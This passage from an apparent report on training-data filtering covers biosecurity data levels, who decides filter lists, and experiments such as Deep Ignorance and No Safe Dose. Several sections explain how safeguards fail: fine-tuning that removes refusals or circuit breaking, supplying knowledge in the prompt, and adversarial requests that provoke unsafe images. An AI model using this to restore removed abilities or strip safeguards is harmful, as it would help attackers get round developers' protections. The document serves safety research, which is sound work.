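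Deciding how much general virology to remove along with the weapons protocols is harder. A developer that fears a pandemic most will remove a lot of it, while one that mainly wants to speed up vaccine research will remove very little. Better evidence on how much this data contributes to dangerous abilities would reduce the disagreement but not end it.

Adult nudity fails the scarcity test badly, which would normally count against filtering it. But Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse images. This supports the argument by Stability AI's founder that an open model should not learn about both nudity and children.

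Filtering may also reduce picture quality less than Stability AI's first attempt suggested. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), removing unsafe images, a wider category than nudity, caused no measurable loss of quality. It also cut the success rate of testers' requests designed to provoke unsafe pictures by about a third, from 28.2% to 18.3%. Whether that reduction is worthwhile depends on how the developer weighs the interests of adults who want to draw nudes against those of people who might find themselves in fake pornography. With hosted access, the developer can block such requests on its server instead.

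Artists have a legitimate complaint about consent and money, but even a convincing imitation of Greg Rutkowski's work is of little use for violence. Letting artists withdraw their work or receive payment addresses their complaint more directly than a misuse filter does, and it does not require anyone to define a style.

### Grading biological data

Knowledge useful for biological weapons varies in how dangerous it is, so simply keeping or removing all of it is rather crude. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, February 2026) proposes sorting data into Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) by how much it could help a model acquire dangerous abilities.

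| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open to everyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants | Managed access, with logs and limits on how fast users can download |
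| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Users with accredited identities |
| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect humans spread, cause severe disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approved uses, with secure computing facilities |
| BDL-4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses could spread better, do more damage or evade immunity better than known natural strains | Screened users, with secure computing facilities and the strictest monitoring |

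For the top two levels, researchers would run their code where the data is stored instead of downloading the data. Staff would check the results before releasing them, and researchers could not take out the raw weights of any model trained on highly hazardous data. Health researchers in England already analyse patient records in a similar way, though not to train large models.

Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics to write the classification rules. Scientists would classify an experiment's data before collecting any, and an institutional or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The Board would review the most worrying experiments itself, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would bind private laboratories as well as those with government grants.

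Most data would stay open, because the controls would cover only newly created data and governments would lift them for a pathogen causing a significant outbreak. A developer would still have to decide for itself which already published data to filter, as the makers of Evo 2 did when they left out viruses that infect eukaryotes.

Bloomfield and colleagues want rules that leave little room for personal judgement. They criticise older American policies for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", but their own levels cover data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain things. They regard the levels as a first draft and expect the Board to replace such phrases with lists of viral families, data types and quantities. Until it does, the proposal has the same weakness on the agreement test as the older policies.

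The scheme also assumes that genetic sequences alone reveal little about how a virus behaves, so it places experimental data on the effects of mutations at a higher level than plain sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone. If models get much better at this, data at BDL-1 could become nearly as dangerous as data at BDL-3, and the levels would need redrawing.

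*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia author who otherwise admires the BDL scheme, raises a practical objection. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus openly on 10 January 2020, and Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Going by the scheme's own examples, even that genome would have counted as BDL-1 data. A panel would have had to decide whether to lift the restrictions before anybody knew how bad the outbreak would be. An exception that starts automatically when a new virus infects people would avoid the wait for a panel's decision, but it would open the data when misuse might be especially tempting.

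### Context, language and culture

Even with a good definition, the same words can be harmless in one context and harmful in another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a user who asks about weaknesses in national plans for responding to biological threats. A health official needs the answer to fix those weaknesses, but an attacker could use it to exploit them. This is a particular problem for training-data filtering, because developers must decide whether to remove a document before anyone has asked a question or explained why they are asking.

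The report adds that the internet's many languages and the cultural biases of content moderation make filtering harder. A word list that works fairly well in English may miss the same material in Swahili, or remove ordinary Swahili conversation. Stranisci and colleagues found such bias in English, where common filters flagged sentences mentioning transgender people much more often than those mentioning cisgender people.

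Some disagreements would remain even if everyone understood the context perfectly. In another of the report's examples, a family cannot agree on euthanasia for a comatose uncle and asks a model how to weigh the arguments. Developers can have the model refuse, follow the median opinion of some group, or adapt to each user, but none of these suits everyone equally. Removing the euthanasia debate from the training data would leave the model unable to explain what the family is arguing about, without making the choice any more neutral.

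Unfiltered training data is not necessarily neutral either. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), an essay on how governments and companies can turn safety methods into tools of censorship, cites studies in which Western models censored themselves when users wrote in simplified Chinese. The developers had not asked for this. The models had learned from the Chinese text that was left after the Chinese government's controls.

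### Researchers who need the material

Vaccine developers need to know which mutations help a virus escape the immune system. Filtering out this information makes a model less useful to them, even if it also slows terrorists. Because honest virologists far outnumber terrorists, a filter could easily hinder hundreds of researchers for every attacker.

Researchers have successfully resisted restrictions before. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Belfer Center, Harvard, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind first offered AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, only through a website for non-commercial use. After scientists complained that they could not run or adapt it, the company published the code and gave the weights to eligible academics on request.

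Developers need not give everyone the same model, however. They could train a filtered model for the public and prepare an unfiltered one for users they have vetted. There are at least two ways to do this without paying for the whole of training twice:

- The developer trains on filtered data, makes a copy of the model, and trains the copy on the removed material. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that a developer could do this reasonably efficiently, while it would remain quite expensive for an adversary.
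- The developer trains one model in a way that concentrates the sensitive knowledge in a small part of its weights. Deleting that part produces the public version. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) counts the ability to produce both versions as an advantage of this method over ordinary filtering.

Someone then has to vet users. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) summarises a plan from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, in which access to a biological AI tool depends on how risky the tool is. The Belfer Center recommends that the US National Institutes of Health develop standard credentials for trusted researchers who work with sensitive data, so that separate checks aren't needed for each database.

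This reply to the researchers' objection is good but incomplete. A professor at a large university will get through the vetting more easily than an independent scientist in Lagos. Vetting can also miss dangerous people. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory and would have passed almost any check. A thief who copies the unfiltered weights also gets everything the filter was meant to withhold. For most biology, releasing a filtered model openly and keeping a guarded, unfiltered one for vetted researchers still seems better than giving everyone the same version, provided the vetting takes days rather than months.

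### Who sets the list

Developers currently decide mostly for themselves which categories to filter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam's developers filtered sexual content and sensitive personal information out of its training data, and that future filtering will include detection designed for individual harms. Developers know their models and can act quickly, but they often lack the expertise to judge the material. Jassi Pannu, one of Bloomfield's co-authors, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that without expert-backed guidance on which data is risky, some leading developers "make their best guess" and leave out viral data.

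Their choices partly overlap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists twelve companies' safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they watch for in their models, and eleven cover biological weapons. For less severe harms, the companies' choices begin to reflect their own interests and circumstances. Stranisci and colleagues took about 257,000 sentences that had passed ordinary data filters and checked them with three models that detect harmful content. More than a third of the flags from Meta's model were for intellectual property, and almost a quarter of those from Alibaba's were for politically sensitive topics.

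A legislature has a better claim to decide for everybody, since voters can remove its members, but it is slow and may choose not to decide. The Belfer Center found no American framework for evaluating the dual-use risks of biological training data. The White House's March 2026 proposals for AI legislation left out biological safeguards, and the president's June order set up a voluntary review limited to cybersecurity. California and New York require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, but the developers still choose what to filter.

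China's 2023 rules require generated content to reflect "socialist core values", and Ball and Hackemann cite reporting that Chinese companies begin by removing "problematic" material from their training data and compiling lists of forbidden keywords. Ball and Hackemann suggest that, at a minimum, no list should violate internationally recognised human rights or serve a few powerful people at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge it. A filter on criticism of a ruling party fails the first condition, and a company's secret filter on criticism of its owner would fail the second.

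Outside experts are best placed to judge whether a dataset would help a model design a more contagious virus, but they have no special authority on whether the public should be able to generate nudes. Virologists may also be too lenient about virology, and biosecurity specialists too strict. This is one reason the proposed Pathogen Data Board would have mixed membership and independent appeals.

Users should have most of the say over a filter when they bear most of the consequences of switching it off. An adult writing a violent novel can reasonably switch off a filter on violent prose. But users cannot make that decision for other people who would be harmed, such as a neighbour depicted in a fake nude or people who might die in a pandemic started with a model's help.

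It makes sense for legislatures to decide what material nobody may possess and to give an expert board limited authority over dangerous scientific data. Developers can handle the remaining misuse risks under published rules, with an appeals process, and leave matters of taste to users. A published list should give each category, the reason for removing it and a review date, so that a filter can be dropped when the reason no longer applies.

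## Filtering the training data of language models

A developer that has decided to remove the core of biological weapons knowledge still has to find it among hundreds of millions of web pages, nearly all of which are about something else. Developers usually define the category, label examples of it, run a fast screen over every page, and pass the flagged pages to a slower classifier. They then choose a threshold for removal, train the model on the remaining data, and measure what the model has learned.

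*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full public account of this work. The team, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained language models from scratch with and without filtering, then tried to give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked.

### Defining the category and labelling examples

The team targeted the knowledge tested by WMDP-Bio as a proxy for real weapons instructions. WMDP-Bio is a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote about dual-use virology, the history of bioterrorism and similar subjects. The answers are close to dangerous knowledge but are not dangerous themselves. According to EleutherAI's short summary, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, this let the researchers be fairly open about their data and results. They still withheld the documents that the filter removed.

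O'Brien and colleagues started with labelled examples from the WMDP project: 24,453 scientific papers containing the target knowledge and 66,360 on ordinary biology. A classifier trained only on journal articles might miss the same facts in the lecture notes, news stories and exam papers found on the web, so the team had one language model rewrite papers in these forms and a larger one judge about 75,000 web documents. This gave them nearly 200,000 training examples.

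A filter's recall is the share of relevant documents that it removes. Its precision is the share of removed documents that are relevant. Researchers often combine the two in a single score, F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that such scores can be misleading in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They wanted to filter out information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write harmful and harmless ones, then compared six kinds of classifier on them. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself, applying a written policy, with an F1 of 0.96. Running it over the whole training set was too expensive, so they used a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task, which scored 0.94.

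Chen and colleagues also tried having the small model flag documents and Claude check them. Unexpectedly, models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the ones Claude wrote. A developer therefore cannot judge a filter by its score on test documents alone, and has to train a model on the filtered data and see what it has learned.

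### The word list and the classifier

The first screen in *Deep Ignorance* was a list of 6,178 terms. A language model extracted scientific terms from 15,231 of the target papers, then checked that each was relevant on its own. The researchers dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers. The final list includes "filoviruses", the family Ebola belongs to, but also "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", which appear in many harmless documents. To reduce false alarms, the screen flagged a document only if it contained at least two of the terms.

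Looking up words takes very little compute. The screen flagged 8.4% of the roughly 410 million documents in the main training set, or about 35 million, and passed the rest.

The flagged documents could then be passed to a classifier. The team fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to sorting text, on the labelled examples. It scores each chunk of a document between 0 and 1, and the filter removes the whole document if any chunk scores above a threshold. O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold as low as 0.0105, which removed about 5% of documents from the smaller set of text used in the last phase of training. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed about 2%.

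The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists high costs among the difficulties of filtering, but building and running O'Brien and colleagues' complete two-stage filter added only 0.83% to the computation needed to train a model. Good labels are harder to obtain, and O'Brien and colleagues benefited because WMDP's experts had already done much of that work.

### What the errors add up to

Suppose a developer has 500 million documents, of which 0.2%, or one million, contain the knowledge it wants to remove. Its filter has 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate. The filter removes 950,000 of the relevant documents and misses 50,000. It also removes 2% of the 499 million harmless documents, or about 10 million, which is more than ten for every relevant document removed.

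If *b* is the share of documents that are relevant, *R* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *Rb* / (*Rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

With these numbers, precision is only 8.7% because of *b*. When relevant documents are rare, even a small error rate on the other documents produces many false positives.

The table below compares three filtering thresholds. A stricter threshold removes documents on weaker suspicion. The error rates in the first and last rows are invented to show the pattern.

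| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Relevant documents missed | Harmless documents removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 80% | 0.2% | 200,000 | 1.0 million | 44% |
| Original | 95% | 2% | 50,000 | 10.0 million | 8.7% |
| Stricter | 99% | 6% | 10,000 | 29.9 million | 3.2% |

Moving from the looser threshold to the original one removes about 60 harmless documents for each extra relevant document caught, and moving from the original to the stricter one removes about 500. Whether the stricter threshold is worthwhile depends on what the last 50,000 relevant documents contain. If they repeat what is in the other 950,000, a model might still learn most of the subject from them, so the developer has reason to be strict. The choice also depends on how much text the developer can spare, and of what kind. Losing 30 million documents out of 500 million is tolerable if they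 are ordinary web pages, but not if they include most of the good writing on immunology.

Filtering in two stages reduces the number of harmless documents lost. Suppose a word list catches 98% of the relevant documents and wrongly flags 8% of the harmless ones. It sends about 41 million documents to the classifier instead of 500 million. If the classifier then has 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, the filter removes 931,000 relevant documents and only about 800,000 harmless ones. Precision rises to 54%, but the number of relevant documents missed also rises, from 50,000 to 69,000, because both stages must flag a document before it is removed. A real classifier would do worse, since the harmless documents flagged by a word list on viruses tend to closely resemble the relevant ones.

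*Deep Ignorance* provides a real example of the problem. Its word list had 98% recall and 44% precision on test documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which proposes an alternative method, cites these figures as evidence that getting good labels at scale is the main difficulty. Precision on ordinary web text was probably much worse than 44%, because more than a third of the test documents were relevant. If 44% of the 35 million flagged web documents had been relevant, nearly 4% of the training set would have been about potential biological threats, which is hard to believe.

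The alternative mentioned earlier is to concentrate unwanted knowledge in a small part of the weights and then delete that part. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites evidence that this still works when labels identify only half of the harmful examples, whereas a filter would leave the unlabelled half in the data. The labelled examples determine which weights store the knowledge, and training tends to store what the model learns from similar unlabelled examples in the same weights.

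### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The last 50 billion tokens had a higher share of scientific papers and instructions. The team kept the amount of training text the same for every model by repeating a little of it for the filtered ones. This makes the comparison fair, but it understates the drawback of filtering for a developer already short of good text.

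The strong filter removed everything that the word list flagged. The weak filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens. For the last 50 billion, it also used the classifier, which kept some harmless science that the word list had flagged. The researchers also trained a model using both stages, the word list and the classifier, throughout.

Measuring what the model didn't know was difficult because someone who always picked the longest answer in WMDP-Bio would score 46%, when chance is 25%. The team therefore dropped the questions that three other language models could all answer from the options alone. In a second test, they hid the options and checked which of the four answers the model assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question.

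| Training data | Biothreat questions, options shown | Biothreat questions, options hidden | MMLU, a broad knowledge test | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Two-stage filter throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

With the answer options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. With the options shown, the weak filter reduced the score from 18 points above chance to 9. Some of the remaining 9 points may reflect skill at multiple-choice tests, which a biology filter would not remove. Scores on general tests barely changed, and most of the weak filter's apparent gain on them comes from one reading test.

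The models were also not very capable. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original WMDP-Bio questions, and they did not turn any of the models into chat assistants. A model that can design experiments might use the biology left in its training data to work out some of what the filter removed, and multiple-choice tests of a model with 6.9 billion weights cannot settle whether it would.

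Filtering had a smaller effect in Anthropic's experiment. At the threshold that Chen and colleagues chose, accuracy on weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They report this as a loss of a third of the model's advantage over random guessing, which would score 25%. Scores for prose, code, general knowledge, and ordinary chemistry and biology did not fall significantly. Mathematics scores were noisier, rising at some thresholds and falling at others. The two experiments used different models, filters and questions, so the difference in their results is weak evidence of which team had the better filter.

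### Putting the knowledge back

Tamper resistance is the main reason to filter data for an open-weight model. O'Brien and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning their models on the papers about potential biological threats. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training.

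Filtering was compared with circuit breaking, which fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. Before any tampering, circuit breaking did about as well as filtering. But it stopped working after the model was fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology, while the filtered models' scores did not change. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could therefore remove a safeguard like circuit breaking by accident.

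Three hundred million tokens is not much, about 0.06% of the text that the models originally trained on, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. They think good training documents would be harder to get than computing time. Making the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000, and a collection of truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble, but nobody knows how good such a collection would have to be. The filter is likely to stop someone who downloads a model and a ready-made dataset, but much less likely to stop a state laboratory with its own virologists.

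The size of the advantage also varies between studies. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested removing medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Restoring the knowledge took only about 1.5 times as much text for a model trained on filtered documents as for one whose developers had tried to erase it after training, though the gap widened as models got bigger. The studies used different erasure methods and model sizes, so their results don't contradict each other, but "ten times" should not be treated as a constant.

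O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology, rather than just keeping them ignorant. They had Claude rewrite the target papers with errors and mixed the altered versions into the training data. This added no clear protection and often raised the models' scores on the biothreat questions. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

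### Information in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract, even though they had never learned the facts during training.

The most important limit on filtering is that a model can still use information in its prompt, and many products built on language models search the web and put what they find there. The researchers observe that a person could use the same search tool without the model, so the model may add little. This argument is convincing when the answer is on one page, but less so when the steps are scattered across many papers. Filtering therefore works best for knowledge that is hard to find or that nobody has written down in one place.

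Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, and combining it with filtering protected better against most attacks than either did alone. But none of the combinations resisted an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information in the prompt, which anyone with the weights can do.

A hosted model's ability to read new material can be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without certain dual-use knowledge and keep that knowledge in a separate database, which the model can consult only for trusted users. A trusted vaccine researcher would get useful answers, and the company would not have to train a second model.

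### Removing words instead of documents

Deleting a whole document is wasteful if only a small part of it needs to be removed. A page about growing vegetables in water, for example, might contain one sentence about food poisoning. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes a filter that works on individual tokens instead. The model still trains on the rest of the page, but the training program either replaces the flagged tokens with a placeholder or leaves them in without training the model to predict them.

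The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping biology, a neighbouring subject. This required labels for individual tokens, which are rare. To make them, the researchers found features inside an existing language model that respond to medical text, used these to label a sample of tokens, and trained a small classifier on the sample. The classifier uses the words on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" means something different in medicine and in computing.

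Token filtering removed as much medical ability as document filtering but did less damage to ability in biology. The difference between the two methods was large in the biggest models. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with flagged tokens hidden predicted medical text as poorly as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the matching unfiltered model used about 1/30 of the computing power. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on medical exams, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

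A model that confidently tells people such things also needs to learn when to refuse, and refusal training worked better after token filtering. A model trained with the flagged tokens hidden refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think a token-filtered model mostly learns to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is enough to refuse a whole subject but not to treat neurology and infectious disease differently.

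They also deliberately corrupted some of the labels, and even a few errors made the filter much less effective. A stricter threshold could compensate, because a large enough model can still learn ordinary subjects from the remaining data. However, the stricter threshold made the model somewhat worse at everything. Their experiments stopped at 1.8 billion weights, and they acknowledge that the trend could reverse in larger models. A much more capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

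### When harmful text is useful

Toxic language seems to work differently. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with one billion weights on a constant amount of clean web text and added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum full of abuse. They varied the share of 4chan text from zero to 25%.

As expected, models trained on more 4chan data were usually more toxic at first. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 100, the model trained only on clean text scored 41.4 and the one trained on 10% 4chan data scored 49.5. But the second model's toxicity was much easier to reduce. Li and colleagues used steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a chosen concept as it generates text. Weak steering reduced toxicity to 36.3 in the clean model and 16.3 in the other, with almost the same small loss in general ability. Fine-tuning on people's preferences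 between answers showed the same pattern, with scores of 38.9 and 27.5, while fine-tuning on example answers made little difference. Beyond 10%, adding more 4chan data made steering less effective.

Their explanation is geometric. A language model represents concepts as directions in a space with many dimensions, but it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept *i* as

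*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*,

where each *v* is an arrow of length one. A value of 0 means that a concept overlaps with no other, and 1 means that it shares a direction with another. In a toy model, a concept that was rare in the training data overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap shrank as examples became more common. If a model has seen little abuse, its direction for toxicity is mixed up with innocent concepts, and pushing against it damages those as well.

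Relying on steering instead of filtering suits hosted access better than open release. Steering happens while the model generates text, so someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it off, and will then have a more toxic model than if the developer had filtered out the 4chan posts.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-weight models on 600 billion tokens, using only safe text until they began adding harmful text that they had made safer. They rewrote some passages to explain the danger, turned the worst into requests followed by refusals, and, for some models, tagged harmful passages. They began adding the treated text at the start of training, after 20%, after 60%, or never.

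With ordinary text generation, models that switched after 20% or 60% were the safest straight after training. The model that saw only safe text throughout was the least safe, as it continued harmful requests most often. After further fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, the model that switched at 20% was the safest. Another method of generation writes several continuations at once and drops those that the model associates with the harmful tag. With this method, starting at the beginning was safest, probably because the model had longer to learn what the tag meant.

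Models that started earlier also saw more of the rewritten material, so the comparison does not separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. Sam and colleagues reply that more rewritten material did not consistently make models safer, which suggests that timing matters as well. General ability varied little, with average scores between 35.6% and 37.2%.

Removing harmful text seemed to make models safer in *Deep Ignorance* and less safe in these two studies because the studies measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model knew particular facts, while Sam and colleagues tested whether it would comply with a harmful request. A small model can agree to help with a weapon without knowing anything useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for scientific knowledge but not for toxic language because precise knowledge comes from a small number of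 documents, while a model can pick up general tendencies such as rudeness or compliance from almost any text. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits all these results. It suggests that developers should filter out the virology papers that matter most but keep some insults so that the model can learn not to repeat them.

### What developers report doing

Most leading AI companies use at least basic data filtering as part of their safety work, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. When O'Brien and colleagues looked in August 2025, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

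OpenAI's account of gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released that month, is typical. The company wrote that it had reused filters from GPT-4o to remove harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, from the training data. It did not publish the filters' error rates or a comparison with an unfiltered model. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published more numbers, but for an experiment, and they do not say whether any released version of Claude was trained on data filtered in this way.

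The American company Reflection released Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion weights, in November 2026. Its developers left filters for individual harms for later, so it is no surprise that Beam still knew about pathogens after the filtering they did do. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives it 61% on a test of laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, the highest score of 13 open models, although the top five were within a point of each other. According to the report, a score of 31% beats the median expert. Beam came only eighth on general molecular biology.

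Reflection justifies releasing Beam anyway on the grounds of marginal risk. It rates Beam's effect on biological weapons risk as "Limited", meaning no material change compared with similar open-weight models. The comparison is fair because several of those models score almost as well on the pathogen test, but small increases in risk can still add up. Reflection also relies on refusal training. In its own tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones, but anyone can fine-tune the weights, which could remove those refusals.

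O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering code more than a year before Beam came out, and their filter added less than 1% to the cost of computation. Cost alone therefore seems a poor explanation for leaving biology unfiltered. A company might reasonably worry that filtering would remove useful science, or doubt that results from a 6.9-billion-weight model would hold for one seventy times larger. It could test both concerns by training a smaller version of its own model on filtered data, and could publish the scores with and without filtering.

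## When a filtered ability comes back in image and biology models

A filtered ability can come back even if the filter catches almost every harmful example in the training data. Sometimes the model combines harmless things it learned. For example, an image model trained without any pictures of stabbings can still depict one by combining men, kitchen knives and red paint, which it learned from other pictures. In other cases, someone with the weights retrains the model on a small set of examples of whatever the developer removed.

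Either way, the developer has a reason to filter more. If removing one kind of material doesn't remove the ability, the developer apparently has to remove the next kind too. This is a technical form of the "where do you stop?" argument, and it doesn't depend on predictions about politics or company habits.

### Why both problems invite more filtering

An image model can combine two harmless ingredients into a harmful picture. To prevent every such picture by filtering alone, a developer has to remove at least one ingredient from each pair. Mostaque took sexual images out of Stable Diffusion 2's data so that the model could not combine them with pictures of children. This also prevented the model from combining nudity with a real person's face, because nudity was an ingredient in both pairs.

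Violence is much harder to filter this way, since its ingredients include knives, fire, cars and uniforms. People are the only element that nearly all the pairs share, and hardly anybody wants an image model that cannot draw people. Checking the pairs one at a time is also impractical. A model that can draw *n* concepts can combine them into *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 499,500 pairs for a thousand concepts, and combinations of three or more add to that total.

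A developer worried about retraining might also want to filter out neighbouring subjects, because a model that already knows them probably needs fewer examples to learn the missing one. But the extra filtering can only make retraining longer or more expensive, and every other user loses those subjects.

How far a developer should give in to these pressures depends on how much of the filtered ability returns and how much of that return more filtering would prevent. Researchers have measured some of this in image and DNA models.

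### Image models trained on no unsafe pictures

The best evidence on images is *No Safe Dose* (May 2026), by a team from German research institutes and Black Forest Labs, which makes the Flux image models. The team started with 7.94 million captioned pictures, all made by other AI models. An automated judge flagged 96,000 of them (1.2%) as unsafe in one of nine categories, including nudity, violence, weapons and self-harm. The team then trained the same 1.2-billion-weight model on different versions of this collection. They removed every flagged picture from one version and duplicated flagged pictures in others to raise their share to 5% and 9.6%.

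Each finished model received 10,000 requests, including 9,000 adversarial ones meant to provoke unsafe pictures. The table shows the share of all 10,000 outputs that the judge classified as unsafe, before and after the further training described below.

| Unsafe share of the training pictures | Unsafe outputs | Unsafe outputs after fine-tuning on safe pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% |
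| 1.2% (as collected) | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% |

More unsafe training data led to more unsafe output, but with diminishing effect. Raising the unsafe share of the training data from 5% to 9.6% added less than one percentage point to unsafe output. The proportion of unsafe pictures also mattered more than their number. When the researchers put the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into a collection of only one million, unsafe output rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. A developer can therefore reduce unsafe output somewhat by adding safe pictures as well as by removing unsafe ones.

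These percentages are for the adversarial requests. On the 1,000 innocent requests, every model produced unsafe pictures about 1% of the time, whatever its training data. Filtering made a moderate difference, and only when someone was trying to get an unsafe picture. The reduction of about a third mentioned earlier is relative to the collection with 5% unsafe pictures. Compared with training on the data as collected, filtering cut unsafe responses to the adversarial requests by about a fifth, from 22.8% to 18.3%.

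A model trained on no flagged pictures still produced unsafe ones in a sixth of the test. The judge might have missed many unsafe training pictures, so the researchers added three more judges and dropped every picture that any of the four flagged. This removed another 14.7% of the filtered collection, but unsafe output fell only to 13.6%. The use of artificial training pictures did not explain the result either, because a model trained on 1.5 million filtered photographs from the web did worse, at 23.1%. Tripling the model's size to 3.6 billion weights barely changed the rate, which was 16.3%.

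The text encoder accounted for some of the remainder. Replacing it with one that other researchers had trained to forget unsafe concepts reduced unsafe output to 9.6%. The team attributes the rest to the image model's ability to compose unsafe pictures from safe ones. It inferred this by ruling out other explanations and did not trace any particular picture back to its components, but the explanation fits the results well.

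The differences between categories also fit this explanation. Removing the flagged pictures cut nudity from 4.5% of all outputs to 2.7%, but violence only from 5.5% to 5.0%. Hateful pictures and self-harm showed no consistent relation to the share of unsafe training data. A model has to be trained on pictures of naked bodies to draw them well. But whether a picture humiliates somebody depends on who is in it and what the others are doing, and a model can learn to draw all of that from harmless scenes.

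Whether the clean model produced an unsafe picture also depended partly on chance. The researchers sent it 256 of the test requests, 16 times each. It never produced an unsafe picture for 57% of the requests, always did for 2%, and did on some attempts for 40%. Someone running a downloaded model can keep trying, so the rate for a single attempt understates how many requests can eventually produce an unsafe picture.

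Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality. On a standard measure of how far generated pictures differ from real photographs, where lower is better, the model trained on filtered data scored 28.1 and the model trained on unfiltered data scored 27.9. Scores for matching the request and for predicted human preference also barely changed. Filtering is therefore worth doing even though its benefit is limited.

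The benefit shrank further after fine-tuning. The team briefly fine-tuned every model on about 3,100 attractive pictures, all of which the four judges had rated safe. Unsafe output rose for every model, including the clean model, where it went from 16.6% to 25.3%. The clean model was still the safest, but the gap between it and the model with the most unsafe data narrowed from 9.8 percentage points to 6.9. The researchers suggest that the extra training made the pictures more realistic, and that a more capable model is also better at drawing unsafe things. A company that only wanted more attractive pictures could accidentally undo much of the filter's effect. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered language models still lacked knowledge of biological threats after fine-tuning on unrelated articles.

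The exact figures are uncertain. Repeated training and testing of the clean model gave results from 11.4% to 20.1%, averaging 17.7%, compared with 21.8% for the data as collected. The team tested only one model design and counted as "unsafe" whatever the judge flagged. For legal reasons, it did not train or test on sexual images of children, so the study does not directly measure how well filtering prevents the worst images.

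### How DALL·E 2's filter removed women

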